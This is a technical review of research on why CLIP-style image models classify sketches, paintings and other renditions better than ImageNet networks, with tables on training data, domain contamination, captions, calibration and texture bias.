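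| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 63.4% | 69.3% | 42.4% | 21.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 50.9% | 38.1% | 46.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 66.9% | 77.8% | 48.5% | 18.5 |

CLIP training cuts the drop in accuracy by more than half for every architecture. Every CLIP model in the table is also 25 to 30 points more accurate than its counterpart on ImageNet-R and 10 to 16 points more accurate on ImageNet-Sketch, although it is 14 to 17 points less accurate on ImageNet.

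Differences in design matter much less. CLIP's ResNet-101 is a convolutional network and its ViT-B/32 is a Transformer, yet their scores differ by at most 1.4 points on each of the three tests. CLIP's drop is 5.9 points smaller with ViT-B/16 than with ResNet-50, partly because ViT-B/16 is a better classifier in general.

Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMP*, tested a newer design called Mamba. A Vision Transformer compares every patch of a picture with every other patch, so the work grows with the square of the number of patches. Mamba reads the patches one after another and updates a running summary:

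$$h_t=\bar{A}\,h_{t-1}+\bar{B}\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C\,h_t+D\,x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the patch at step $t$, $h_t$ the summary, $y_t$ the output, and $\bar{A}$, $\bar{B}$, $C$ and $D$ are learned quantities, some of which depend on the patch. In the Mamba-2 version $\bar{A}$ is a single number $\lambda$ times the identity matrix, so a patch's influence fades as $\lambda^k$ after $k$ steps. VMamba, the image encoder in this study, scans the picture along four paths so that every patch receives information from all directions.

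Shabtay and colleagues trained all their models identically on CC12M, a set of 12 million image-text pairs. The image encoders had about 86 million parameters each and started from weights pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The Transformers used Meta's language model LLaMA as their text encoder, and VMamba used a Mamba language model. FlexViT is a Transformer that handles varying patch sizes, and RoPE-ViT uses rotary position encoding, which takes the distance between two patches into account when comparing them.

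| Image encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT | not given | 42.9% | 21.7% |
| FlexViT | 38.3% | 45.4% | 24.6% |
| RoPE-ViT | 40.7% | 47.8% | 27.4% |
| VMamba with Mamba-2 text encoder | 43.5% | 46.6% | 27.0% |

Shabtay and colleagues' claim that Mamba leads on ImageNet-Sketch holds only for top-5 accuracy, where the version in the table beats RoPE-ViT by 54.2% to 53.1%. Its top-1 accuracy is 0.4 points lower, and it is also 1.2 points lower on ImageNet-R. Since Mamba does better than RoPE-ViT on photographs, it loses more on sketches, 16.5 points against 13.3. Shabtay and colleagues suggest that Mamba's features may transfer less well when the visual style changes strongly.

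The claim that Mamba-2 is more robust than RoPE-ViT is based on an average over five test sets. Nearly all of the advantage comes from ImageNet-O, where Mamba-2 leads by 9.7 points. Without ImageNet-O, the two averages are 31.6% and 31.5%.

The experiment is also small. Its best model scores more than 20 points lower on ImageNet-R than OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which was trained on over 30 times as many image-text pairs. Every encoder started from weights trained on ImageNet's labels, so those weights may account for some of the differences between models. On ImageNet-R, switching from a plain ViT to RoPE-ViT made a much bigger difference than switching from RoPE-ViT to Mamba.

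### Training methods

Bolya and colleagues found that rotary position encoding also helps at large scale. They started from an ordinary ViT-L/14 and changed the training procedure step by step, keeping the 2.3 billion training pairs and the amount of computation fixed. They tracked accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy over six test sets: ImageNet, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and three sets of photographs.

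| Change | Gain on ImageNet | Gain on the six-set average |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of 64,000 pairs in place of 32,000 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Different optimiser, with a higher learning rate | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Final stage at 336 pixels | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Rotary position encoding | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Attention layer to combine the patches | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The average rose two to three times as fast as ImageNet accuracy. Bolya and colleagues conclude that better technique can improve robustness without more data, while ImageNet accuracy depends more on the amount of data.

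Their own final scores suggest that this applies more to difficult photographs than to renditions. The contrast shows up on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 B/16 | 78.2% | 55.0% | 91.7% | 68.9% |
| Perception Encoder B | 78.4% | 62.4% | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| SigLIP 2 L/16 | 83.1% | 84.3% | 95.7% | 75.5% |
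| Perception Encoder L | 83.5% | 89.0% | 95.2% | 73.4% |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | 85.0% | 90.5% | 96.6% | 77.4% |
| Perception Encoder G | 85.4% | 92.6% | 96.5% | 76.5% |

At every size, Meta's model is ahead on both sets of photographs, while Google's SigLIP 2 is ahead on both sets of renditions, by 0.9 to 2.8 points on sketches. Bolya and colleagues rank their largest model first by its average over all the shifted sets, which does not show this difference. A user who wants to sort drawings would do slightly better with SigLIP 2.

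The cause is hard to isolate because the two families differ in several ways. SigLIP 2 learned from 10 billion image-caption pairs, and Perception Encoder from 5.4 billion pairs selected by a different method. SigLIP also learns to decide whether each image and caption match, while CLIP learns to pick the right caption from all those in a batch. SigLIP 2 is also trained to write captions. Video data seems to matter little, since Bolya and colleagues' largest model gained 0.4 points on each set of renditions after further training on 22 million captioned videos.

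### The survey of 255 models

Tu and colleagues looked for such influences across a much larger group: 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 127 ImageNet models trained without captions. The CLIP models' training sets ranged from 3 million to 2 billion image-caption pairs, and their image encoders included both convolutional networks and Transformers. The 127 ImageNet models included networks trained only on ImageNet, networks first trained on larger collections, and eight trained by comparing images without text.

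Like Taori and colleagues, they fitted a line to the models' scores and looked for groups of models that fell off it. On a set of ImageNet photographs labelled with what makes each one unusual, zero-shot CLIP models did better than expected from their overall accuracy on six of ten factors, including unusual colour, shape and texture. They did worse on unusual poses and on objects only partly in view. Models trained on OpenAI's data followed a different line from those trained on LAION. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs followed the same line, just as Taori and colleagues' networks had followed one line when trained on different fractions of ImageNet.

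On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the survey concentrated on calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the predictions into $M$ groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

Group $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions, with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_m$. A model that is 90% confident about each of 100 paintings and classifies 70 of them correctly has a calibration error of 0.20 on that group.

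Earlier work had found zero-shot CLIP models unusually well calibrated. Tu and colleagues found that this held mainly for the models trained on OpenAI's data. Models trained on the 80-million-pair LAION set were clearly worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet networks.

Temperature scaling, which divides the scores by one constant before the softmax, removed most of the calibration error. For a zero-shot classifier, this amounts to changing the scale $\alpha$. It doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Tu and colleagues chose the constant on half of ImageNet's validation photographs. After scaling, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than the other groups on the shifted sets too. For a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, the average calibration error over seven test sets fell from 0.13 to 0.05. Someone sorting paintings can therefore get more reliable confidence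 values by choosing the constant on labelled photographs, without labelled paintings.

### Chat models

Many chat models that accept pictures contain a CLIP-style image encoder. One family, LLaVA, passes the output of a frozen encoder to a language model, which answers in words. Tu and colleagues tested six LLaVA models on ImageNet-D, a set of computer-generated pictures of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials. They did not test these models on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch.

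Each question offered the correct class and the three incorrect classes that another model, the selector, had scored highest for that picture. With a ResNet-50 as selector, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 picked the correct class for 90% to 95% of the pictures, depending on the kind of change. The best LLaVA model with the same encoder got 89% to 92%.

When the ViT-L/14 itself selected the wrong answers, its accuracy fell to between 13% and 14%, while the same LLaVA model got 42% to 57%. The classifier scored below the 25% expected from guessing because the wrong answers were the ones it had rated most likely, so the test exaggerates how much a language model adds. Even on these questions, SigLIP alone scored 65% to 69%, more than any LLaVA model, so a better image encoder helped more than adding a language model to a weaker one.

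### Classifiers in use

LAION used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 CLIP model to filter poor image-text pairs out of its collections. That model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is only 42%, but the ViT-B/32 trained on the pairs it kept reaches 49%. A model can evidently be useful for filtering drawings even if it often misnames them. Deciding whether a caption fits a picture is easier than choosing among 1,000 names, and a filter needs to be right only on average.

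Posters, comics and memes often contain writing, which can also mislead CLIP, and neither test set was designed to measure this effect. Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong class in eight places on each of ImageNet's validation photographs. The CLIP models were far more easily misled than ordinary ImageNet networks, with accuracy about 35% lower on average. CLIP learned from captions and responds to words in a picture as well as to objects, so it may misclassify a drawing with a misleading word on it even if it would classify the same drawing correctly without the word.

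Filtering violent or sexual images is a different task from classifying the images in ImageNet-R, where a painted lighthouse and a toy lighthouse have the same correct label and a good model ignores the medium. A safety filter may have to consider the medium, because its rules can allow a nude in a painting but not in a photograph. It also uses a threshold, so its errors depend on calibration as well as on which class scores highest. A model with 96% accuracy on ImageNet-R will probably recognise what a painting depicts, but that score doesn't measure how many harmless paintings the filter would block.

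## What the training data contributes

The comparison of OpenAI's and LAION's ViT-B/32 models showed that changing only the training set can move accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by seven points. To find out which property of the data causes the difference, researchers have to change the training set deliberately and train a new model. The largest effect they have found comes from image style. A CLIP model trained on 57 million natural images (photographs and pictures with similarly realistic texture) classifies about 22% of renditions correctly. Replacing 16 million of those images with renditions raises the figure to about 41%.

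### An early warning from Instagram

Hendrycks and colleagues found a hint of this in 2020, before OpenAI released CLIP. Their paper introducing ImageNet-R also tested pretraining, in which a network learns from a larger collection before it trains on the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes. One ResNet-50 had first trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes and 14 million images. A larger network, a ResNeXt-101 with 88 million parameters, had first learned to predict the hashtags on about a billion Instagram images. The table gives error rates, and those for photographs cover only the classes that are also in ImageNet-R.

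| Network | Pretraining | Error on photographs | Error on ImageNet-R | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21K | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | none | 6.2% | 57.5% | 51.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 | Instagram | 4.1% | 24.2% | 20.1 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered the error on renditions by 1.1 points, hardly more than it lowered the error on photographs. Pretraining on Instagram images lowered the error on renditions by 33.3 points. Part of the difference could come from quantity, since the Instagram collection is about a hundred times larger than ImageNet-21K. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that ImageNet's annotators rejected paintings and drawings, while artistic renditions are common on Instagram and probably stayed in the collection. They couldn't see the training images, so they couldn't tell whether ImageNet-R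 was a distribution shift for the Instagram network. They therefore relied on the ImageNet-21K result and concluded that pretraining hardly helps.

The Instagram network, which has no text encoder and never trained on whole captions, classifies 75.8% of ImageNet-R images correctly. That is 6.5 points more than OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a CLIP model with about as many parameters in its image encoder. A model can evidently learn to recognize renditions well without matching images to sentences.

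### The same images with and without captions

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet network in the size of its training set, the images in it, the captions, the task of matching images to captions, and the prompts used at test time. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated these factors in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They could set size aside because earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness.

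"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" isolates the effect of captions by using one set of images with both class labels and real captions. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the researchers looked up each photograph's original title, description and tags. This gave them captions for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs, a dataset called ImageNet-Captions. The captions are as loose as web text usually is (a picture of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night"), but 94% contain the class name.

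Fang and colleagues then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the pictures and captions, and trained the same encoder architecture as an ordinary classifier on the pictures and labels. They also trained classifiers on parts of the dataset so they could compare models with similar accuracy on photographs.

| Training signal | Share of the images | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
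|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr captions | 100% | 31.5% | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| Flickr captions, with OpenAI's text encoder held fixed | 100% | 38.3% | 15.5% | 5.0% |
| Class names in templates | 100% | 50.5% | 17.4% | 7.5% |
| Class labels | 30% | 29.3% | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Class labels | 40% | 33.8% | 13.0% | 4.7% |
| Class labels | 60% | 41.2% | 16.7% | 7.2% |
| Class labels | 100% | 48.7% | 21.6% | 10.8% |

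With the images held fixed, captions added no robustness. The model trained on Flickr captions was 2.2 points more accurate on photographs than the classifier trained on 30% of the labels, but no better on ImageNet-R and slightly worse on sketches. Using a text encoder pretrained on OpenAI's 400 million captions improved the model's accuracy on all three tests, but its accuracy on renditions was still about what a classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would get. Captions made from class names gave the best accuracy on photographs but lower accuracy than the labels on both rendition sets.

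The models in this experiment are weak. An accuracy of 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch is well above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but far below the 35.5% that OpenAI's ResNet-50 model reaches. Nearly all the training images were photographs, so the experiment can't show whether captions help a model that trains on several styles.

In a further experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the varied images but discarded almost all the text. They used YFCC-15M, the 15 million Flickr pairs that Shi and colleagues also used. They started from a network trained on the images alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one picture. They then labeled 1.7 million images by searching the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names, and fine-tuned the network on those images without using a language model. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet, against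 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the YFCC captions. On the shifted test sets, they report averages of 18.8% for the classifier and 19.9% for CLIP. The separate scores in their appendix suggest a slightly lower average for the classifier, about 17.5% over four sets, so the gap with CLIP may be a little larger than the reported averages indicate.

Fang and colleagues also ruled out the matching task and the prompts as explanations for CLIP's robustness. SimCLR and similar methods, which compare images with each other, produced little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet alone. Among more than a hundred prompt variations, the few that raised effective robustness did so only by lowering accuracy. They conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training images, and that captions help indirectly by letting developers collect varied images without paying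 anyone to label them. They did not establish which property of the images matters.

### Mixing data from different sources

If varied data makes a model robust, combining several sources should help. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* with ResNet-50 CLIP models. They trained on six sources of 5 to 15 million image-text pairs each: Flickr (YFCC), LAION, Conceptual Captions (web images with their descriptions), Reddit, the stock image agency Shutterstock, and Wikipedia.

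All six sources produced the same relation between accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, its replication, but the relations differed on other tests. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, while LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did clearly better than the rest on ImageNet-R. The Reddit data did best on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied scenes. Style may explain this pattern, since stock agencies sell many illustrations and the Reddit data comes from forums chosen for posts that are mostly photographs. However, Nguyen and colleagues did not count the renditions in each source.

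A CLIP model trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had effective robustness between that of models trained on either source alone, so mixing did not combine the sources' strengths. Training on all 30 million pairs gave the same result. When accuracy under distribution shift is plotted against ImageNet accuracy, models trained on each source fall on a separate line, and changing the proportions of the mixture moved the model smoothly from one line to the other. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, gave a result on the same line as a model trained on the mixture. This makes it possible to predict a mixture's effective robustness without training a model on it.

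They explain the pattern with a simplified model that has two classes and a linear classifier. Each dataset has a direction $\theta$, the line along which its two classes differ, and a signal-to-noise ratio $\rho^2$, which is higher for easier data. Suppose a model learns from data with direction $\theta$, and two test sets have directions $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. For large datasets, its accuracies $A_1$ and $A_2$ then satisfy approximately

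$$\Phi^{-1}(A_2)=m\,\Phi^{-1}(A_1),\qquad m=\frac{\rho_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{\rho_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}$$

Here $m$ is a slope that depends only on the data, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit, which stretches accuracies near 0% and 100% much as the logit does. The cosines measure how closely the training data resembles each test set. The number of training images and the details of the training algorithm cancel out, so all models trained on the same kind of data lie on the same line.

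An invented example shows why training on a mixture of two sources gives a sketch accuracy between those of the two sources. Suppose the photograph test has a direction of 0° and the sketch test 60°, with equal noise. Training data at 0° gives a slope of cos 60° / cos 0° = 0.5, and training data at 30° gives a slope of 1. An equal mixture of the two has a direction of 15° and gives a slope of cos 45° / cos 15° = 0.73. If all three models classify 80% of the photographs correctly, the model trained at 0° gets 66% of the sketches right, the one trained at 30° gets 80%, and the one trained on the mixture gets 73%.

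The theory also covers filtering, as when LAION used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to discard pairs whose image and text had a cosine similarity below 0.3. It predicts that filtering with a robust model improves the data, but that a model trained on the filtered data will do no better than the filtering model. On sketches, however, the LAION ViT-B/32 does better than the OpenAI model that did the filtering. Real web data must therefore contain something missing from the theory, which assumes two classes and a linear model. The many drawings and product pictures online are an obvious candidate.

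### Copies and close matches

A simpler worry is that the training data contains the test images themselves. CLIP's developers used a duplicate detector to find such images in 35 test datasets, then compared a model's accuracy on each full test set with its accuracy after the duplicates were removed. The median overlap was 2.2%. Removing the overlapping images changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets, and the largest apparent benefit from overlap was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs.

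Copies of test images in the training data may matter so little because their captions seldom contain the answer to the test question. The largest overlap, 21.5%, was on a test of identifying the country where a photograph was taken, but the copies' captions often didn't include the location. The developers caution that they couldn't check how many duplicates their detector missed among 400 million images. Cherti and colleagues searched LAION-400M and found that removing near-copies from the tests also hardly changes the scores of models trained on LAION.

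A training image can be very similar to a test image without being a copy. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) measured similarity as the cosine between two image vectors from a CLIP model, which reflects both content and style, and found that similarity to the training data predicts accuracy well. A LAION-trained model correctly classified 35% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings that had nothing much like them in LAION, and up to 69% of those that had a duplicate there.

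To measure the effect, they removed the closest images and trained CLIP again. ImageNet's own training set provided the standard for what counted as too close. Let $t$ be a test image, $s$ the similarity, and $\mathcal{I}$ the ImageNet training set. They removed a LAION image $x$ if

$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\in\mathcal{I}}s(t,z)\quad\text{for at least one test image }t$$

In one study, researchers started with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without internal duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images with the caption "a photo of a" and the class name. They made a second version by removing every LAION image that was more similar to a test drawing than the closest ImageNet image was. They trained a ViT-B/32 from scratch on each version.

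| Images removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% |
| Closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% |
| Closest to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% |
| Closest to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% |

Removing the 8.3 million images closest to ImageNet-Sketch, about 4% of the training set, lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test by 5.4 points. The retrained CLIP model got 44.78% of the sketches right, while an ordinary ImageNet network with the same accuracy on photographs would get about 14%. Leaving ImageNet's images out of the training set lowered accuracy on sketches by the same amount, from 48.61% to 43.22%.

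Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. They attributed most of the remaining 30 points to the scale and diversity of the data, which they thought led the model to learn features that generalise better. They did not claim to have removed every sketch. That would have required a classifier for sketches, and they doubted that anyone could define the category cleanly. For example, a tattoo or a small drawing on a photographed object might or might not count as a sketch.

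### Training without renditions

OpenAI's researchers had already found that CLIP classified only 88% of images correctly on MNIST, an easy test of handwritten digits. A simple linear classifier on raw pixels does better. When they searched CLIP's training data, they found almost no similar images. They took this as a sign that CLIP does little to solve brittle generalisation and relies on a training set so varied that most test images will resemble something in it.

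If so, a model could do well on ImageNet-Sketch without having seen any of its drawings, as long as it had trained on many others. This is called domain contamination: the training data contains images in the same style as the test set, even if none is a copy. To measure its effect, Mayilvahanan and colleagues built the classifier in 2024 that they had considered difficult to build the year before.

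One annotator sorted 19,000 random LAION images into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases, using the texture criteria that they also applied to the test sets. They trained candidate classifiers on 13,000 of these and kept the other 6,000 for choosing and testing them. All the candidates build on a CLIP ViT-L/14, and they chose a different one for each of two tasks:

- To find natural images, they fine-tuned the model to choose among the three categories.
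- To find renditions, they trained a classifier to separate renditions from everything else and used its output to estimate a density ratio. If the classifier has trained on equal numbers of both groups and gives an image the probability $c$ of being a rendition, then $c/(1-c)$ estimates how many times likelier the image is among renditions than among other images.

The classifiers used the same strict thresholds as for the cleaned test sets, set with a target of 98% correct decisions. At these thresholds, they accepted only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions in a validation sample. They sorted the 200 million images in LAION-200M into 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural), 16 million renditions and 127 million uncertain images, which were set aside.

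Based on the same sorting, renditions make up an estimated 7.9% to 13.9% of LAION-200M, depending on the threshold, but only 0.4% to 1.2% of ImageNet's training set. Even at the lower estimate, LAION-200M has more than 12 times as many renditions as ImageNet's training set has images in total.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained four ViT-B/32 models from scratch on 57 million images each. The first model's images all came from LAION-Natural. For the next two, they replaced 13 million and 16 million of the natural images with renditions. The fourth model's images were a random sample of LAION-200M. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions. The rendition sets are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five from DomainNet, a collection that covers 345 classes in several styles.

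| Training images | Photographs | Renditions | Renditions, cleaned test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.88% | 21.98% | 17.81% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 37.28% | 40.48% | 40.78% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 36.92% | 41.46% | 42.07% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.62% | 40.66% | 39.58% |

Swapping 16 million renditions into the training data almost doubled accuracy on renditions and left accuracy on photographs unchanged. On the cleaned test sets, which exclude stray photographs, accuracy more than doubled. The model trained only on natural images does worse on the cleaned sets than on the standard ones, presumably because it recognised some of the stray photographs in the standard sets.

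At each training-set size tested (4, 16, 30 and 45 million images), the model trained only on natural images reached about 40% of the accuracy of the model trained on a random sample on most of the cleaned rendition sets. The two were about equally accurate on the sets of photographs. The natural-only model's effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch was also much closer to that of ordinary ImageNet networks than to that of a CLIP model trained on renditions.

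The natural-only model still recognises some renditions, so some of what it learns from photographs carries over. In another experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues added increasing numbers of renditions to fixed sets of natural images. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions, but adding a few renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of natural images. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on photographs, though the gains shrank quickly.

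The paper also reports the best ratio of renditions to natural images, but inconsistently. The text puts it between 1:3 and 1:1, while the caption of the corresponding figure puts it between 1:1 and 3:1. Both ranges include an equal split. In either case, the best mixture for a user who cares equally about photographs and renditions has a much larger share of renditions than LAION does.

### Why the two experiments agree

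Removing the 8.3 million training images closest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy by about 5 points in 2023, while removing renditions altogether lowered it by about 19 points on average in 2024. The drop was smaller in 2023 because many renditions remained in the training data. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their new classifiers to the 2023 training sets, they found at least 11 to 13 million renditions.

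Even the set with the most images removed still contained about 12 million renditions by the strict thresholds, or 6.4% of its 187 million images. There were nearly 16 million before the removal, so the 2023 procedure deleted only about a quarter of the clearly recognisable renditions. In the 2024 experiment, 13 million renditions among 57 million images were enough to raise accuracy to the level reached with a random LAION sample, so the 12 million left in 2023 could easily have had a similar effect.

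The 2023 measurements still hold, and they show that a CLIP model can recognise a drawing without having trained on a very similar one, as long as it has trained on many other drawings. The 30-point lead over an ordinary ImageNet network seemed to come from the scale and general diversity of web data, but the 2024 experiment suggests that much of it comes from the drawings and other renditions that remained in the training data. The two papers share a first author, who describes the later work as a direct challenge to the earlier one.

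### How far the result extends

All the models in the 2024 experiment use a ViT-B/32, a small image encoder by current standards, and none trained on more than 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold at larger scales because the natural-only model lagged by the same proportion from 4 million to 57 million images, a 14-fold range. Today's leading models train on billions. SigLIP 2, for example, trained on 10 billion pairs, 175 times as many as their largest set. A large enough collection of photographs might include enough unusual textures, lighting and poses to close some of the gap, though the experiment found no sign of this in the range it measured.

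Using a small encoder is probably a less serious problem. Wang and colleagues found that the design of the image encoder mattered much less than CLIP training did. Fang and colleagues also found that models trained on the same images had similar effective robustness whether they learned from labels or captions.

The annotator separated natural images from renditions mainly by whether they preserve fine texture, so LAION-Natural contains pictures selected for realistic texture. A model trained only on these pictures is likely to rely on texture, perhaps more than a model trained on an unfiltered collection of photographs would. The filter also removed ambiguous pictures, such as photographs of sculptures among real objects or collages of photographs and drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect that pictures with elements of both styles are especially useful for learning to connect the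 two, but they did not test this.

The replacement experiment partly addresses this concern. The 16 million renditions also came from a strict filter, and adding them to natural images restored accuracy without any ambiguous pictures. However, the researchers did not control which objects appear in each group. If LAION's renditions show more cartoon animals and fewer car parts than its photographs do, part of the gain on renditions could come from better coverage of the tested classes. Accuracy on photographs didn't rise when they added renditions, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

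If 2% of the images the classifier accepted as natural were something else, however, LAION-Natural would still contain about a million drawings or ambiguous pictures. A training set without any such images might therefore give even lower accuracy on renditions than 22%.

### New combinations of object and style

The 2023 experiment left open whether a model can recognize a sketch of a dog if it has trained on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs, but never on a sketch of a dog. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested such cases in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*. They started with ImageNet-Captions and photographs from DomainNet, and added chosen styles and classes from the rest of DomainNet. They kept the model, the training procedure and the approximate size of the dataset the same.

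The main results come from CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Each model chose among all the DomainNet classes and was scored on its accuracy on sketches of one fixed group of classes (the test classes). The other styles were clip art, infographics, paintings and very simple doodles.

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of the test classes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
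| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Other styles and sketches that include the test classes | 44.3% |

A model trained on clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, gained 10.6 points on sketches, closing 43% of the gap between the model trained on photographs and the one trained on sketches of the test classes. Training on one kind of rendition therefore helps with others. The 2024 experiment could not show this because it used only two broad categories. However, no mixture of other styles made the models good at simple doodles. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to a lack of visual features shared between the doodles and the other styles.

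Adding sketches of some of the classes on the answer list didn't help with the others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If every training sketch shows one of a few dozen objects, the model can learn to choose one of those objects whenever the image is a sketch, even if it shows something else. To test this, they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not on the list, taken from ImageNet-Sketch. Accuracy rose by 7.9 points without the other styles and by 8.8 points with them.

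The training set from 2023 resembles the mixture that reached 36.9%. It no longer had the sketches closest to the test drawings but still had many sketches of other things and pictures in other styles. In Kempf and colleagues' experiment, that kind of mixture closed 70% of the gap with a model trained on sketches of the right objects. Their models are small and their training sets far smaller than LAION, but they found the same pattern with larger base collections of 3 and 12 million pairs, two Transformer image encoders, and the SigLIP loss.

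### What captions may still add

Kempf and colleagues also repeated the experiments with ordinary classifiers trained on labels. These became more robust when the training data covered more styles, but the CLIP models consistently did better. CLIP's advantage seems to conflict with the finding by Fang and colleagues that captions add nothing to robustness.

One possible explanation is that the captions in the earlier experiment had no useful information to add. ImageNet-Captions consists almost entirely of photographs, so naming the style would rarely distinguish one image from another. In the mixtures used by Kempf and colleagues, some captions followed the pattern "a {domain} of a {class}". If a model also trains on sketches of other things, the caption "a sketch of a dog" gives it a reason to treat the pencil lines as separate from the dog, which the label "dog" alone does not. Nobody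 seems to have tested this explanation directly, and the captions in these mixtures came from templates, so messier web text might not have the same benefit.

Kempf and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that richer captions make CLIP more robust. They also cite a third that links CLIP's matching loss to separate representations of objects and their attributes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues accept that detailed captions seem to contribute, but they consider the images more important. The evidence for the images is stronger, because removing renditions from the training data roughly halves accuracy on renditions, and no experiment on captions has shown an effect of that size on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch.

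### Tests for models that have seen everything

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch came from Flickr and Google Images, so any large collection of web images will contain pictures like theirs. Testing a web-trained model on an unfamiliar style therefore requires either images from another source or training data that excludes the style. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) tests CLIP on 33 datasets that differ from ImageNet to varying degrees. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP does worse on the datasets that are less like ImageNet, which is consistent with domain contamination, according to the paper. It proposes training the encoders to recognise an image's style while making the final classification independent of it. *LAION-C* (2025) introduces a benchmark designed to be out of distribution for models trained on web-scale data.

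## Whether the drop shows reliance on surface texture

A photograph of an elephant shows its outline and its wrinkled skin, while a pencil drawing may show little more than the outline. A network that recognises elephants mainly by their skin would fail on the drawing. This is the texture hypothesis, the best-known explanation for the losses on drawings and paintings. Experiments support part of it, because ordinary ImageNet networks rely on fine surface detail more than people do. But drawings also lack colour and background, and the usual measure of texture reliance poorly predicts accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

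### Images whose shape and texture disagree

The standard test of reliance on texture comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), by the group that later measured how well people recognise the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. The paper defines an object's shape as the contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including those inside the outline. It defines texture as a region with the same statistics throughout, such as a patch of fur or a wall of identical bottles.

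Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds. Networks and people recognised nearly all of them, in colour and in grey. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes of the same objects, and the gap was larger still on line images of their edges. The researchers did not treat this as proof of texture reliance. The networks had trained only on photographs, so they might have failed because silhouettes and line images were unfamiliar. The same objection applies to any result on ImageNet-Sketch.

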